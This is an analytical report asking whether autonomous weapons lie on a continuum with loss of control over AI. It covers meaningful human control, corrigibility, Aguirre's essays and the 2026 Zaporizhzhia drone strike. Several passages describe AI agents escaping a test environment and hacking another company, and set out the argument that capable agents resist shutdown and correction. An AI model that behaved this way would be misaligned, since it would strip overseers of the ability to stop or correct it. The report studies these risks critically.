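# Do autonomous weapons lead towards loss of control over AI? The continuum argument and its critics

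## What is the continuum argument, and who makes it?

The continuum argument is that autonomous weapons on today's battlefields and a future loss of control over AI are parts of one process. In this process, people first let machines choose targets, then let them conduct fighting that moves too fast for anyone to follow, and finally let them make strategic decisions on which the survival of states depends. Most people who make the argument fear a global catastrophe from advanced AI. They use it to reply to critics who consider that fear speculative and point out that machines are already helping to kill people.

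The argument combines two literatures that developed separately, one on the law and ethics of weapons and the other on the safety of AI systems, and takes its main terms from both.

### The terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect air-defence radars. It flies around until somebody switches a radar on, then homes in on the radar and crashes into it. By this definition, autonomous weapons are old. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) trace weapons that need no guidance after launch back to the sound-tracking torpedoes of the Second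 World War, and note that dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with automatic anti-missile guns.

Some governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a committee of the UK Parliament that the British definition seemed to treat any weapon that follows identifiable rules as merely automated, and to reserve "autonomous" for weapons with mysterious inner workings. Read that way, the definition allowed Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, to answer a call for a ban in 2016 by denying that fully autonomous systems existed yet. The supposed process in the continuum argument has hardly begun under this narrow definition, though it has been running for about eighty years under the broad one.

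A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The AI system that the Israeli military used to select targets in Gaza is an example, if an officer still approved each strike. A person who has only seconds to approve a recommendation may be deciding very little in practice.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own intermediate actions. A coding agent, for instance, writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again until the program works.

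In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it almost the same way and lists abilities that researchers track as early signs, including self-replication and resistance to shutdown. A full example would be an agent that copied itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach and kept working there. Gordon (2026), in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, recounts a smaller incident from the summer of 2026, in which two experimental OpenAI agents escaped a sealed test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Such an escape meets the definition only if people cannot then readily regain control of the system.

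### Two movements and a complaint

Humanitarian campaigners seek limits on weapons because of the harm they do to people. On autonomous weapons, they work mainly through the coalition Stop Killer Robots. According to its *About Us* page, the coalition formed in October 2012, went public in 2013 and now has more than 300 member organisations and partners in over 75 countries. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated it until 2021, had earlier helped to win the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The coalition wants a similar treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Its standard is meaningful human control, which means that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. These campaigners want humans to keep making the decision to kill, and, as Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* pointed out, most of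 them do not fear a robot uprising.

Campaigners for a ban have had their own slope argument from the start. When their coalition launched, Human Rights Watch (2013) wanted a ban before investment, doctrine and technological momentum made the weapons impossible to stop. This slope ended in a world full of killer robots, which could come about without any machine escaping everyone's control.

Catastrophic-risk advocates work mainly to prevent extinction or global disaster from advanced AI. Among them, the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has the longest record on weapons. It opposes the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote its study *Control Inversion*, on why superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. The institute also campaigns against autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapons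 Systems* calls for a ban on those that target people, are highly unpredictable or function beyond meaningful human control, and lists an open letter on the subject with 34,378 signatures. The institute moves easily between the two agendas. Its list for a general audience, *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), starts with unpredictability and runaway escalation and finishes with accountability and the laws of war.

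The institute is unusual in this. Maas and his co-authors found that, with few exceptions, research on global catastrophe had paid relatively little attention to military AI and concentrated on future systems from outside the defence sector. Conversely, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises specialists in military ethics for concentrating on physical weapons and dehumanisation and giving too little weight to loss of control.

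Humanitarian critics make the simpler objection that fear of a future superintelligence is speculative, while machines already help to kill people. After leading AI scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a May 2023 statement, Noema published a version of this objection in reply, warning that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and the public from present harms, including military misuse of AI. By 2026 the critics could also point to reported deaths. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test two years earlier, with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten drones descended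 on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants.

On 6 July 2026, civilians died when Russian drones with no link to their operators flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drones' makers had trained them to find fuel canisters. Moffett, a specialist in the law of war, writes in *Faster, not wiser* (2026) that one drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Sparrow, who wants these weapons banned, is less sure that the drone was fully autonomous, since people had chosen the kind of target, the petrol station and the moment of launch. He thought the attack was new mainly because civilians had died and the Russians had used a widely available chip.

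An Amnesty International official told Common Dreams, in *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), that autonomous weapons are "no longer a hypothetical future threat". Superintelligence, by contrast, is still hypothetical.

The continuum argument is a response to two complaints about the focus on superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence may never arrive, or may not be dangerous. The second is that the focus on it draws attention away from present harms, which would be a problem even if the danger were real. The continuum argument answers both by treating the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and a future loss of control as stages of one process. If they are, a person who works on the later stage is not neglecting the earlier one.

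Some humanitarian writers have recently adopted part of the argument. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, applies the language of lost control to AI in targeting. Gordon, writing for peace-movement readers, treats the OpenAI breakout and lethal drones as one story.

### The argument in steps

Writers who use the argument tend to state some of its steps and leave the rest implicit. The full argument is roughly as follows.

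1. Armed forces already let some weapons select and attack targets, and they rely on software to recommend many more.
2. Competition rewards speed. A force that waits for a person to approve each attack loses to a force that does not wait, so both sides delegate more.
3. When such systems face each other, they react faster than people can follow. A skirmish can grow into a war before anyone has decided on one, and commanders come to want machines for the strategic decisions as well.
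4. That larger work takes planning over many steps, so armed forces give it to AI agents, along with access to weapons, networks and command systems.
5. AI agents sometimes pursue their goals in ways that their operators neither intended nor foresaw, and greater capability makes them harder to correct.
6. A state that depends on such agents in a conflict cannot easily take its decisions back, and the agents may act to prevent it.

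The continuum argument's conclusion is that loss of control over AI is a later stage of a process that autonomous weapons have begun, so anyone who wants to prevent loss of control has reason to resist autonomous weapons.

Published versions vary in how much of this they include. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places autonomous weapons on a single scale that ends in existential threats. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, concentrates on the final step and treats superintelligence itself as the weapon. It argues that building superintelligence would mean ceding control of the most powerful weapon ever made "to the weapon itself". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) leaves out the intermediate steps and claims that autonomous weapons without responsible human oversight are already enough for an existential threat, even when they cannot change their own goals. It does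 not explain how a homing drone would endanger humanity, so for this report's purposes it only asserts the conclusion.

Some premises are better supported than others. Premise 1 is documented fact. Premise 2 describes a real pressure, but speed is only part of it in Ukraine. Sparrow notes that drones there pursue a designated target on their own because jamming cuts the link to the operator. A side with an unjammable link would have less reason to delegate, which premise 2 does not reflect.

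The argument is weakest in the step from premise 3 to premise 4, because the two premises concern different kinds of machine. The Zaporizhzhia drone could recognise a propane tank and steer at it, but it could not draw up a plan, and further use of such drones will not give them that ability. Scientific work on loss of control concerns a different class of system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that armed forces will come to trust general-purpose systems partly because they have used the simpler ones.

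Premise 6 combines two different outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes them, following the earlier *International AI Safety Report*. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems' judgement. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. Premises 1 to 4 lead quite naturally to the passive kind, which can happen without AI systems resisting humans if commanders dare not go back to slower methods. Many catastrophic-risk advocates fear the active kind most, and the argument for it depends almost entirely on premise 5. That premise is about how AI agents behave, and whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone having built autonomous weapons.

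### Three claims in one

Saying that two things lie on a continuum can mean at least three things, and people who use the argument slide between them.

The likeness claim is that autonomous weapons and loss of control are the same kind of problem. Finding the same failure, arising through the same steps, in a weapon and in an advanced AI agent would support the claim, and a remedy that worked for both would support it further. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is an attempt in this direction. It examines failures in control systems that have an AI component and infers some characteristics likely to contribute to a wider loss of control, though it grants that the cases themselves are not examples of it. Weapon failures whose causes and remedies differ from those of AI agents would count against the claim. Zaporizhzhia seems to be such a case,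 because a drone strayed from its path and its users had been willing to treat every fuel canister as a target. Better navigation or more scrupulous commanders might have saved three lives, but neither would help against an agent that hides what it is doing from its developers.

A broad enough definition of loss of control can also make the likeness claim trivially true. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. By that standard, a stray drone counts as a loss of control, but so do many ordinary failures that frighten nobody. A likeness that broad gives no reason to expect extinction at the far end of the continuum.

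The causal claim is that autonomous weapons make loss of control more likely. This version best fits the name "continuum" and needs the strongest evidence. Supporting evidence would be armed forces that delegated targeting and then, through the same budgets, doctrine and habits of trust, delegated larger decisions sooner than comparable forces that had held back. Long periods of delegated targeting that did not lead to larger delegations would be evidence against it, and automatic guns on warships are an obvious possible example. Military rivalry may also drive states separately towards autonomous weapons and towards reckless use of AI agents. The two would then rise together without one causing the other, and a ban on the weapons would not reduce the danger from AI agents.

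*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) comes close to stating the causal claim. It hypothesizes that conflicts other than those between great powers make it more likely that someone will deploy misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, or give them risky powers where others cannot easily detect and correct the result. The paper acknowledges that there is less evidence for these mechanisms than for those linking such conflicts to great-power escalation or catastrophic terrorism, and it assesses them only qualitatively. However, its hypothesis concerns conflict in general, and autonomous weapons may or may not be part of the mechanism.

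The precedent claim is that rules for autonomous weapons would help to govern advanced AI later. Evidence for it would include definitions, inspection methods or working relations that negotiators carried over from talks on weapons to talks on AI. If they carried nothing over, or if a failed weapons treaty persuaded governments that limits on AI cannot hold, that would count against the claim.

None of the three claims entails another. Two diseases can resemble each other without one causing the other, and doctors can learn from an outbreak of one how to manage an outbreak of the other. Similarly, even if drones never bring loss of control over AI any closer, a treaty on them might be excellent practice for managing that risk. A critic who refutes the causal claim therefore still has to answer the case for working together. Showing that the two problems are alike also doesn't establish that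 banning drones would reduce the risk of extinction.

### Aguirre's essay of 2020

The physicist Aguirre gave the fullest early statement of the argument in November 2020, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. A 2016 arms-control essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, had already answered its title question with "To Survive", but Aguirre (2020) went further by connecting the weapons to the control of advanced AI.

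He posted the essay on a forum for effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to wherever they will do the most good. He opened with his strong impression that parts of that community doubted whether autonomous weapons were important. His readers already feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, and wanted to know why they should care about autonomous weapons too.

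The reply to humanitarian critics has to apply the same considerations in the opposite direction, and some of them no longer work. A reader who fears AGI may well accept that a weapons treaty would be good practice, but one who thinks AGI is a fantasy will see no value in practicing for it. The essay will do little to change that reader's opinion, because Aguirre takes the danger for granted.

The essay gives three reasons for concern. First, governing autonomous weapons would provide practice and set a precedent for governing AGI. Aguirre supports this with a list of parallels between the two problems. Second, some autonomous weapons amount to weapons of mass destruction. Third, autonomous weapons of all kinds could make war more likely, including nuclear war, and he compares the expected deaths with the number of soldiers the weapons might save.

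Of the three claims, Aguirre's essay supports those about precedent and likeness well, but offers little support for the causal one. He comes closest to the causal claim when he writes that letting machines decide to take human life "sets a terrible precedent" and hopes that caution learned from weapons might spread to other powerful AI. He also excludes cyberweapons and any military AI that assists human judgement, "from strategy to target identification". That was a sensible way to keep the subject manageable in 2020, but it leaves out decision-support systems and strategic advice, the stages that would have to connect a drone to humans losing control of the war room. Aguirre does not object to delegation in general. His main target is weapons that hunt people, and he would very probably not object to automated defences against missiles.

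Aguirre's argument about mass destruction does not depend on the continuum. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army or much other support. Small armed drones that recognise human targets would fit this definition. Aguirre supposes that a manufacturer could make them for $100 each. If half of them succeed, each death costs $200, which he doubles to $400 to cover delivery. A hundred thousand deaths would then cost $40 million, and the drones might fit inside one shipping container. By comparison, a single nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development. The drones in this scenario stay under their owner's control, and the argument would hold even if superintelligence proved impossible.

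It also faces more practical objections. One critic commented on the essay that drones at that price had a range of about 100 metres, that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that no terrorist group could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines. In the Bakhmut test, ten drones killed at least two people, which may be below Aguirre's figure of one death for every two drones, though a single battlefield test is a poor guide to a crowded street. Maas and his co-authors use the term "global catastrophic risk" only for events that kill at least a million people across several regions. In 2023 they judged that autonomous weapons were worrying but unlikely to reach that scale in the near term, given the weapons' cost and how many anyone could produce.

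## Do the two movements mean the same thing by control?

The likeness claim holds that autonomous weapons and loss of control over AI are the same kind of problem. Much of its appeal comes from the word "control", which both movements use. Humanitarian campaigners want meaningful human control over weapons, and catastrophic-risk advocates fear that people will lose control of AI. However, the two literatures define the word for different purposes, and a machine can satisfy one definition while failing the other. If the definitions matched, a drone that kills with no operator watching and an AI agent that evades its developers would be a small and a large case of the same failure.

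### Control as the campaigners use it

Meaningful human control began as a proposal for a legal rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the British organisation Article 36 put the idea at the centre of the debate. In a series of papers, the organisation argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks.

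*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out three objections to autonomous weapons that the proposal responded to. The first is that machines of the near future will not be able to tell fighters from civilians, or weigh harm to civilians against military gain, as the laws of war require. The second is that it is wrong in principle to leave a person's life or death to a machine. The third is that when an attack goes wrong, there may be nobody a court can fairly hold responsible.

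Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but it gave lawyers and engineers little guidance. One scholar thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures already secured meaningful control. Others insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory that could settle such disputes and give designers requirements to meet.

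They start from cases where a person is present but not in control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but decides nothing. A person may also have real power over a machine without knowing what it can do or being able to react properly in time. Criminal courts usually look for knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity before they convict, so a law that simply named such a person as responsible would be unfair and hard to enforce.

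For a better account they turn to the philosophy of free will, particularly John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control". On that theory, people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes like any other event. Kozlovski (2025) explains the theory's two requirements in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A responsible person must be able to recognise reasons and act on them, and the decision must be that person's own, not the product of drugs or brainwashing, for example.

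Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these requirements to machines. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. Their tracing condition requires that people can always trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Kozlovski explains that this person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. After an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the company could not have met this condition just by declaring the safety driver responsible. It would have needed to give the driver suitable training and the technical means to act on that responsibility.

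"System" here covers the machine and the people and institutions around it, so the account is more permissive than it first appears. A homing torpedo cannot take the law into account, but a navy that fires it only into waters containing nothing but enemy warships could arguably meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that high autonomy and human control are compatible. The campaigners' standard leaves less room for autonomy because it requires people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

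People still use the term "meaningful human control" in different ways. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes common operating principles because practitioners seemed to be extending the idea in different directions. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) treats meaningful human control in military settings as a matter of degree, which depends on the operation and on how competent the available people and machines are.

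### Control as the safety literature uses it

Writers on AI safety usually ask whether people can stop, correct or constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues surveyed their definitions and found that most concern control of the AI itself. They put the latest International AI Safety Report in this group because it refers to AI systems operating outside human control. Other definitions refer to a failure of oversight, or to AI systems that undermine it. None of the definitions they collect depends on who would be accountable for any harm.

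The tracking condition is close to what AI researchers call alignment, which means that a system reliably does what people want it to do. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with control theory in engineering, which concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour changes when its controllers' reasons and goals change.

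Tracing has no such counterpart in AI safety. AI safety, in turn, has a concept that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions leave out, called corrigibility. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain it as a requirement that an agent follow its human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A corrigible agent shuts down when somebody tells it to, whatever it was doing.

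A system could meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose a superintelligent AI looked after humanity wisely and nobody could switch it off. It would pass the tracking test but would not be corrigible. It would probably fail the tracing test too, because no person would understand its capabilities well enough to answer for what it did. Aguirre, the physicist who wrote the 2020 essay on autonomous weapons, made a related distinction on the podcast Clearer Thinking between AI that is safe and AI that is under control, and gave parents as an example of something aligned that keeps you safe.

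Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also uses the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", but means something different by it. He wants powerful AI to remain a tool under such control, which he says has two parts. People should be deeply involved in what the system does and should not delegate key decisions to it. Where the system acts alone, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do, by stating the probability of a failure and giving a reason to believe the number. He treats responsibility separately, proposing stricter legal liability for developers. So a campaigner and Aguirre could both demand meaningful human control over weapons but disagree about whether a given weapon had it. A very reliable homing missile with a published failure rate would meet much of Aguirre's requirement for a guarantee, but the failure rate would not show whether the person who fired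 the missile had good reason to.

Chin and his co-authors define control much more broadly. They separate an "entity" that sets goals, such as a person, a company or an army, from the "system" it uses to achieve them. To be in control, the entity must be able to set and change its goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in its way, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. The goals of the system's parts must also fit the goals of the whole. AI can disrupt any of these, and people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

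The paper uses autonomous weapons as an example of two different things. The first is AI taking over the whole loop of sensing, deciding and acting, as it does in self-driving cars. The second is AI ending a person's ability to set goals, which a weapon does by killing the person. In the second case the victim loses control, and a rifle would have the same effect. This is very different from what catastrophic-risk advocates usually fear.

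However, the paper's advice to ask who has lost control, and at what level, is useful for judging particular cases. When a lorry crashes, for example, the driver has lost control, but the delivery company still has control if it can deliver the goods in another lorry.

### Seven parallels and three properties

Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* supports the likeness claim with seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Four concern politics. Both technologies invite a natural and dangerous race, and secrecy is likely in both. Military and national government involvement is inevitable in autonomous weapons, while in AGI military involvement is possible and government involvement is likely. These parallels seem sound, but they would fit nuclear weapons almost as well, and nobody thinks that a nuclear weapon and a superintelligence fail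 in the same way. The parallels matter mostly to the precedent claim, because diplomats would face similar obstacles in both cases.

The claim that autonomous weapons and advanced AI are alike has to rest on the other three parallels, which concern the machines and the people who use them. Both technologies raise major questions of ethics and responsibility. Unpredictability and loss of control are key issues for both. The source of danger also changes in the same way, from incompetence in early versions to competence in later ones.

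That last parallel covers two different dangers. A highly competent killer drone is dangerous because it does what its owner wants, whereas Aguirre thinks a highly competent AGI is dangerous because it may stop doing what anyone wants.

Aguirre has a stronger argument about ethics. Engineers can make a weapon that kills enemies effectively long before they can make one that does so lawfully. He suspects that this gap may be wider than in any other use of AI, and that closing it may be as hard as building AGI. The problem closely resembles alignment, because in both cases engineers know how to make a machine pursue a target but not how to make it respect everything else people care about.

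Aguirre describes a dilemma that arises when autonomous weapons fight each other. A weapon's owner wants to know in advance how it will behave, but an enemy who also knows can exploit it. Designers therefore have a reason to make the weapon flexible and harder to predict, even for its owner. Aguirre compares the result to the control problem in AI. The outcome may be similar, but the cause differs, since an arms designer deliberately makes the weapon unpredictable, while an AI developer gets unpredictability as an unwanted effect of training.

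Five years later, in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argued more specifically that the worst risks of advanced AI arise when a system combines high levels of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considered systems that lack one of these easier to manage. His examples of the least problematic systems include an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under its present regulation and would not face the strict liability he proposes for systems with all three properties.

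Aguirre does not apply this scheme to weapons, but it would put a drone that finds propane tanks and crashes into them in the same category as the bidding bot. The drone is far more dangerous to people nearby, but it lacks the combination that, on his account, makes AGI a threat to human control. He comments only briefly on weapons themselves. He lists life-and-death decisions among the things that people should not automate, and would deal with them by applying and extending existing law. He also writes that any AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is not.

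The later account weakens the earlier parallels, especially the one about unpredictability. Aguirre now says that narrow AI has predictable scope and behaviour, even if its results surprise people. A chess program may find a move no human would have foreseen, but it will only play chess. With general-purpose AI, all three can be unpredictable. A narrow weapon can therefore hit the wrong thing, but it will not start doing an unrelated task such as hacking.

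Aguirre could make two replies. The first is in a footnote, where he warns that pushing hard on any of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) tends to raise the others. But his example is that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The likeness claim requires the reverse, that increasing autonomy tends to increase generality. Homing torpedoes have been autonomous since the Second World War and have not become general.

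The other reply is better. Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task, but a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it as reliably as safety demands. The same is surely true of a weapon that has to recognise a soldier trying to surrender, or notice a family at a petrol pump. An army that tried to make its autonomous weapons obey the laws of war would need AI that is more general, so an improvement that humanitarian law seems to call for would bring the weapons closer to the systems that worry Aguirre. How much this matters depends on whether armies want lawful weapons enough to pay for them.

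More recently Aguirre has emphasized autonomy more. His essay *Control Inversion*, quoted in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), argues that AI absorbs power from people as it becomes "more intelligent, general, and especially autonomous". Autonomy alone does not have that effect. The Harpy, the Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar, adds to the power of the army that launches it. Aguirre also sees a tension in an agent being both obedient and autonomous, and that may well be true of an agent with wide abilities. The Harpy is both without tension, because it is too narrow to pursue anything except radars.

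### The drone at the petrol station

The strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a good test because commentators have read it both as a case of people losing control of machines and as an ordinary use of a homing weapon. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a New York Times investigation. According to Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They had examined wreckage from the Molniya drone that killed three civilians and from other Molniya drones that hit the city.

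The drones carried video cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is sold for robotics and machine vision. The Russians had not encrypted the module, so the experts could look at the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course. They said its code also showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

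All this evidence comes from one side in a war. The Times photographed the modules in two other drones, and its article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed. Still, the missing antennas are physical evidence that is hard to dismiss, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. The drone's behavior in its last seconds is less certain, because investigators had to infer much of it from the design.

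According to the reports, people made most of the decisions. Operators chose the petrol station, programmed the course and launched the drone. Before that, people had trained the software to recognise propane tanks and decided to build a drone that nobody could call back. The software had to hold the course and, on the final stretch, pick out a tank and steer for it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching a tank.

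Neither the operators nor the software seems to have selected the three people who died. But anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can foresee that people will be near it.

Gordon reads the strike as a machine escaping control. After describing the two OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment, she asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping "the few constraints on their actions" that armies impose. She then says this is already happening in Ukraine, and describes drones that make their own life-or-death decisions.

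The evidence does not support this, because nobody has reported a constraint that the drone escaped. It flew towards the place its operators had programmed, looking for the kind of object its makers had trained it to find, and hit an obstacle. Gordon's claim that the constraints were few is better supported. But they were few because the army that launched the drone had left safeguards out, which is a different problem from an agent getting past them.

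Sparrow, speaking to Jacobin, gives nearly the opposite reading. Since people had chosen the target and launched the drone at it, he says, "there's not an enormous amount of choice going on there". He compares the drone with older weapons such as the Harpy and an American anti-ship missile that flies in waves and ranks the ships in front of it. Once one missile has destroyed the most valuable ship, the next goes for the second most valuable. He also likens the drone to Ukrainian drones that pursue a designated target despite jamming.

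That last comparison understates what was new. Meduza notes that machine vision had previously worked at scale only after an operator had chosen the target, whereas the new drones leave the final choice to the software. An operator who picks a target through a camera sees the scene shortly before the attack and may notice somebody running for shelter. Nobody looked at the scene in Zaporizhzhia. This difference is serious for humanitarian campaigners, and it only just makes the drone an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But it doesn't make the drone any more like an AI agent that works against its developers, so Sparrow has the better argument about whether the two are alike.

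The drone failed tracking, one of the two conditions for meaningful human control. It responded to one of its operators' reasons, the wish to hit fuel, but could not respond to the people in its way, who were the most important moral fact on the scene. The people using it did not make up for this failure, as a navy might by firing only into empty sea. The other condition, tracing, looks much easier to meet. A court with access to Russian records could probably follow the chain of people who trained, programmed and launched the weapon. It is less clear whether any of them understood how badly the drone navigated among buildings, though Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May, which would have given some of them time to find out.

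Read literally, the usual definition of loss of control applies for a few minutes, because after launch the drone was acting outside anyone's control and nobody could regain it. But the definition also applies to a bullet for a second or two. Catastrophic-risk advocates fear a loss that lasts and that nobody chose, whereas this one ended when the drone exploded. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the operators lost control at the level of the flight, because the drone lacked the means to deal with a building. If their larger purpose was to try out the system, they may have kept control at the level of that purpose and learned what they wanted to know.

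### Four machines compared

Sparrow's comparisons suggest a more systematic test. If autonomous weapons and AI agents lie on a single continuum, the important properties should increase steadily along it. The table compares an anti-tank mine, the Harpy, the Zaporizhzhia drone and a general-purpose AI agent, such as one that writes and runs software, on four questions.

| | Anti-tank mine | Harpy | Zaporizhzhia drone | General-purpose AI agent |
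|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Its designers and the soldiers who laid it | Its designers and the crew that launched it | Engineers chose the kind of object; operators chose the station | Developers and a user, but it sets many smaller goals itself |
| How wide is its choice of action? | To explode or not | Where to fly in an area and which radar to hit | How to hold its course and which tank to hit | Anything that its tools and permissions allow |
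| Can people intervene? | Yes, by clearing it, at some risk | Hardly, once it is hunting | No, because it has no antenna | Usually, by stopping the program |
| Does it resist correction? | Only if somebody has fitted a device against removal | No | No | It can, if it is capable enough and correction would thwart its goal |

People set the main goal in all four cases, but the agent is given a broad task and has to work out the steps itself. Aguirre adds that an AI system can form goals of its own that are only indirectly connected to its training. None of the three weapons does anything comparable.

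The range of choice does widen from left to right, so the idea of a continuum fits quite well here. Sparrow points out that even a modern anti-tank mine chooses in a sense. It can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and some mines count passing vehicles so that the first mine explodes when the whole column is inside the minefield. He finds it hard to worry much about that. The Harpy and the drone decide more, but only where to fly and what to hit. The agent has a much wider range of options. The escaped OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in search of tools for a test, a step that no one had listed for them.

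The order does not hold for intervention. People have the least power over the drone, which nobody can reach after launch, and the most over the ordinary agent, which usually runs on a computer that somebody can switch off. A military planner who considered only intervention would call the drone the least controllable. But the drone is unreachable because its makers left out the antenna. They could add one, though jamming might then cut the link.

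Resistance to correction separates the agent from all three weapons. The usual argument for expecting this resistance does not assume a survival instinct or malice. A machine with a fixed objective and enough foresight would recognize that people might switch it off or change its instructions, which would keep it from reaching the objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that a sufficiently capable machine can therefore be expected to acquire resources in advance and defend itself against interference.

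The Zaporizhzhia drone also had a fixed objective, but it could not resist being recalled because it had no model of its operators and could not work out that they might recall it. Resistance requires a kind of planning that homing weapons do not have at all, and more training in finding propane tanks would not produce it. A mine with an anti-handling device kills people who try to lift it, but only because its designer intended that.

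Chin and his co-authors blur this difference when they discuss goals that people can no longer change. They mention systems that nobody can practically switch off because they are operating far away, and connect this difficulty with corrigibility. A drone that cannot receive an order and an agent that evades one need different remedies, even though a commander may see them as the same problem. An antenna would help with the drone, but not with the agent, which has received the order and is working around it.

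### What is left of the likeness

A weapon that always did what its operators intended would remove the safety worry but not the humanitarian one. Suppose the drone had rounded the building and struck a propane tank, exactly as intended. No one on the Russian side would have lost control, but the explosion might have killed more people.

The two ideas of control can even call for opposite designs. Aguirre raised this problem in a 2020 essay, where he asked what an intelligent weapon should do when its commander gives an illegal order. If it can refuse, armies risk having weapons that nobody can correct. If it can't, they lose a barrier to atrocities that exists now because human soldiers sometimes refuse. The tracking condition supports a case for refusal, because it requires the weapon to respond to moral reasons, whereas a corrigible weapon would follow the order. The severity of the conflict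 depends on whose reasons the weapon must track, a question Kozlovski counts among the main difficulties of the whole approach. If only the commander's reasons count, the conflict nearly disappears, but civilians lose most of their protection.

The strong form of the likeness claim is therefore wrong. The weapons that armies have used so far fail in different ways from the agents that catastrophic-risk advocates fear, and a fix for one would often not help with the other. Two narrower similarities are better supported.

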